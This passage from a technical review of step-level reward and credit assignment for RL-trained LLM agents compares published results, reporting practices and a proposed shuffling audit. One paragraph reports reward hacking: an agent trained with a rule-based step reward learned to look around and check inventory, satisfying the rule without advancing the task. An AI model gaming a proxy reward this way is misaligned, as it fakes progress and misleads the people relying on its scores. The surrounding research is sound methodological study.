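| Other change to the data | 0.1 | 1.0% | 2.6% | −0.1 |
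| Error | −0.1 | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 |

Some rows add up to about 100% and others don't, so the percentages may not all measure the same thing. The lookup result holds either way. An agent has to look up a reservation before changing it, but lookups are equally common in successful and failed runs, so rewarding them doesn't help the agent tell good behaviour from bad.

Modecrua and colleagues also estimated each type of call's share of the gradient. With outcome rewards only, correct and partly correct calls received 86.4%. With the first set of step rewards, their share fell to 47.5%, while the share for lookups and other data changes rose from 0% to 26.5%. These shares are hard to interpret because an outcome reward normally gives every turn some weight, including lookups.

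The step reward and the outcome could also have opposite effects. In a failed run, a lookup's own reward gave it an advantage of about +0.05, but the outcome contributed about −0.87, so the update discouraged the lookup. This does less harm than the example suggests, because the outcome encourages lookups in successful runs.

The calibration procedure has four steps:

1. Collect runs and sort the calls by kind.
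2. Measure how strongly each kind correlates with success.
3. Set its reward in proportion to the correlation, or to zero if the correlation is weak.
4. Check that the resulting advantages have the intended signs, and repeat if they don't.

The researchers also reduced the weight of the outcome term and discounted later rewards. These are the results for a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 new tasks, with four attempts at each:

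| Training | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.0% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 480 | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome only | 60 | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, first step rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| First step rewards, revised advantage formula | 251 | 56.5% |
| Calibrated step rewards | not reported | 69.5% |

Most of the 14-point drop from 68% to 54% may be due to a difference in learning rate rather than to careless step rewards. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the drop to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run, 25% to the spread of the gradient, and 5% to conflicting signs. By that estimate, the rewards account for about four points. No experiment changed only the learning rate, so this split is uncertain.

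The two outcome-only runs raise further doubts because they also differ by 14 points, even though MT-GRPO's formula should reduce to GRPO's without step rewards. Modecrua and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different seeds, so we can't tell how much the results vary by chance. The calibrated rewards beat outcome-only MT-GRPO by 1.5 points, or three attempts out of 200.

A 4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. It scored 63.8% before training, 64.6% with outcome rewards and 57.3% with the first version of the step rewards. Three versions trained with calibrated step rewards scored between 59.1% and 68.0%. The best of them also had a changed prompt and many more training steps.

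The frequency check is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra work once the runs exist. But a step's correlation with success doesn't measure its effect. If every run makes lookups, they can't correlate with success, even though the agent would start to fail without them. The correlation would appear only once the agent stopped making them, so a developer should repeat the check as the agent changes.

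### Turn-level advantages that lowered a score

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, report another negative result. They trained tool-calling agents in a simulated environment, where an 8-billion-parameter language model played the user, produced the tools' responses and graded the finished runs. In one experiment, they replaced the advantage for the whole run with one for each turn, based on a turn score r:

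- (r + 1)/2 if r is zero or positive
- (r − 1)/2 if r is negative

With a 4-billion-parameter agent, the score on multi-turn tasks fell from 35.6 to 33.0, compared with 32.1 before any training. On two sets of single-turn tasks, one score fell and the other rose, each by less than a point.

Tang and colleagues call this a naive design and note that the advantages don't average to zero. A neutral turn, for instance, gets +0.5, so the update makes it more probable. Adding the same constant to every weight would only create noise, as the baseline argument shows. A more serious problem is that the formula jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 at a score of zero, so a tiny change in the score can reverse the update. It also drops the comparison between complete runs, which was essential in other experiments.

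The result is therefore stronger evidence against this formula than against turn-level credit. It is weak evidence even against the formula, because the 95% confidence interval for the original score is 32.4 to 39.0 and each method was trained only once.

### What 42 papers report

These weaknesses are common. Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments:

| What the paper reports | Papers, out of 42 |
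|---|---|
| A matched comparison with credit for whole runs | 40 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| An ablation that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| The extra cost as a number | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
| Uncertainty from repeated training | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Seven more papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures how much results vary when the same trained model is tested again, but not how much they vary between training runs. Repeated training was more common in papers on agents and multi-agent systems (9 of 27) than in papers on reasoning (1 of 15). The 42 papers are not a random sample, and the audit covers what they report, not whether their methods work.

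Matching the compute budget matters because a step scorer uses compute that could go to more runs. At a 5% success rate, increasing the group size from 8 to 16 cuts the share of groups where every run fails from 66% to 44%. A fair comparison would give GRPO the larger groups if they use the same amount of compute as the scorer. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares these two uses of compute.

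Most of the papers isolate the credit method, but removing a step signal changes several things at once. The updates become smaller, runs in failed groups stop contributing, and the agent no longer learns which steps scored well. An experimenter can test whether this last change matters by keeping the scores but shuffling them across steps.

### Experiments that scramble or simplify the signal

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one such test. Its method, GACA, combines credit for the whole run with GiGPO's credit for single steps:

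weight = (1 − λ) × run advantage + λ × step advantage

GACA makes λ larger for responses that were improbable by the standards of the run, on the theory that the agent had a real choice there. The table shows success on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent:

| Choice of λ | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Always 0 (run credit only) | 85.94% |
| Always 0.5 | 93.05% |
| Always 0.75 | 92.41% |
| Always 1 (step credit only) | 84.60% |
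| Set by GACA | 96.88% |
| Set by GACA from scores shuffled within each run | 88.54% |

Shuffling λ lowered the score by 8.3 points, but this probably overstates the value of choosing λ well, because random changes in λ also add noise. GACA's average λ was about 0.75, so its 4.5-point lead over a constant 0.75 is a fairer estimate. Shuffling also changed only how much each step advantage counted, not the advantages themselves. The results come from one training run per version, and the scores are probably somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 128 tasks they report scores on.

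*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares the steps in failed runs with a reference and tests where to place credit among them. Letting all steps compete for credit, instead of starting with the earliest, raised success on ALFWorld by 3.3 points over three seeds. But it also gave credit to more steps, so the gain may not come from placement alone.

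The iStar ablation comes closest to a test of averaging. Crediting each step with its own reward worked better than adding the step rewards to the outcome reward.

Fan and colleagues replaced DM-PRM's probabilities with a rule that gave 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective actions and 1 to all others. After 60 training iterations, the agent succeeded in 11.4% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. The agent had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. Each figure comes from one training run. Because the rule measures something different from DM-PRM's probabilities, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if those probabilities were converted to yes or no.

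*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) includes a cleaner shuffling test, though outside agent training. A generator writes programs for another model to learn from, and each program earns a reward based on how it relates to that model's recent learning. Shuffling the rewards among the programs kept their distribution the same but gave much worse results, so the benefit depended on which program received which reward. Reversing the sign of the rewards left the model worse than a randomly initialized one.

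Even random rewards can improve a language model, so comparing a trained agent only with its untrained version does not show whether the agent used the information in its step rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same model on identical runs with identical random rewards. One checkpoint improved more on average, and its results varied more. A random-reward control therefore has to start from the same checkpoint as the method it checks.

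### A proposed audit

None of these agent experiments scrambles the step scores while keeping everything else the same. The following procedure would do so by combining the controls above, but it is a proposal, not an established test.

1. Before training, score a few hundred runs. Measure how many groups fail completely, how much the scores vary within runs, and how often each kind of step occurs in successful and failed runs.
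2. Fix the model, tasks, learning rate, number of updates and rule for choosing a checkpoint.
3. Calculate the step credits as usual, including any normalization. Alter them only at the last moment, just before adding them to the outcome advantage.
4. Train each version with several seeds and test it on tasks that played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

The step credits in the sneaker run would change as follows:

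| Version | Search | Canvas shoe | Recovery | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Shuffled within the run | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Averaged over the run | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Sign only | +0.275 | −0.275 | +0.275 | +0.275 |
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign-only version gives every credit the average size of the original credits, so that the updates stay about as large. Each run should shuffle the credits in a new random order and swap them between turns of similar length, because a trainer that applies the credit to every token gives long turns more influence.

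Over many shuffles, each step's credit averages out to the run's mean credit, so the shuffled and averaged versions push the agent in the same direction on average and differ mainly in noise. If the credits are exact advantages, their mean is the outcome minus the starting value, divided by the number of steps. The averaged version should then do about as well as outcome-only training.

A further version should use outcome rewards only but spend the scorer's compute on extra runs. The comparisons would have these meanings:

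| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Original beats both shuffled and averaged | The agent learns from which step received which score |
| Averaged matches original, and both beat outcome only | The gain comes from comparing whole runs, so one score per run would be enough |
| Averaged beats shuffled | Credit on the wrong steps does harm |
| Sign only matches original | The agent gains nothing from the exact sizes, so simpler labels would do |
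| Outcome only with extra runs matches original | The step scores aren't worth their cost |
| Original does no better than outcome only | Either the scores contain too little or the training method wastes them |

A developer can test which of the two explanations in the last row is right by replacing the scores with better ones on a small set of tasks, for example by running many rollouts from restored states. If training then improves, the original scorer was the problem; otherwise, the problem is probably the training method.

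Most of the audit's compute would go to repeating training runs with different seeds. With five seeds for each of the six versions, it would take 30 runs. Published results for GRPO on ALFWorld have a standard deviation of 3.6 points. With that much variation, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the audit couldn't reliably detect effects smaller than about 4.5 points. A developer with less compute could first test whether the placement of the scores matters by comparing only the original, averaged and outcome-only versions, which would take 15 runs.
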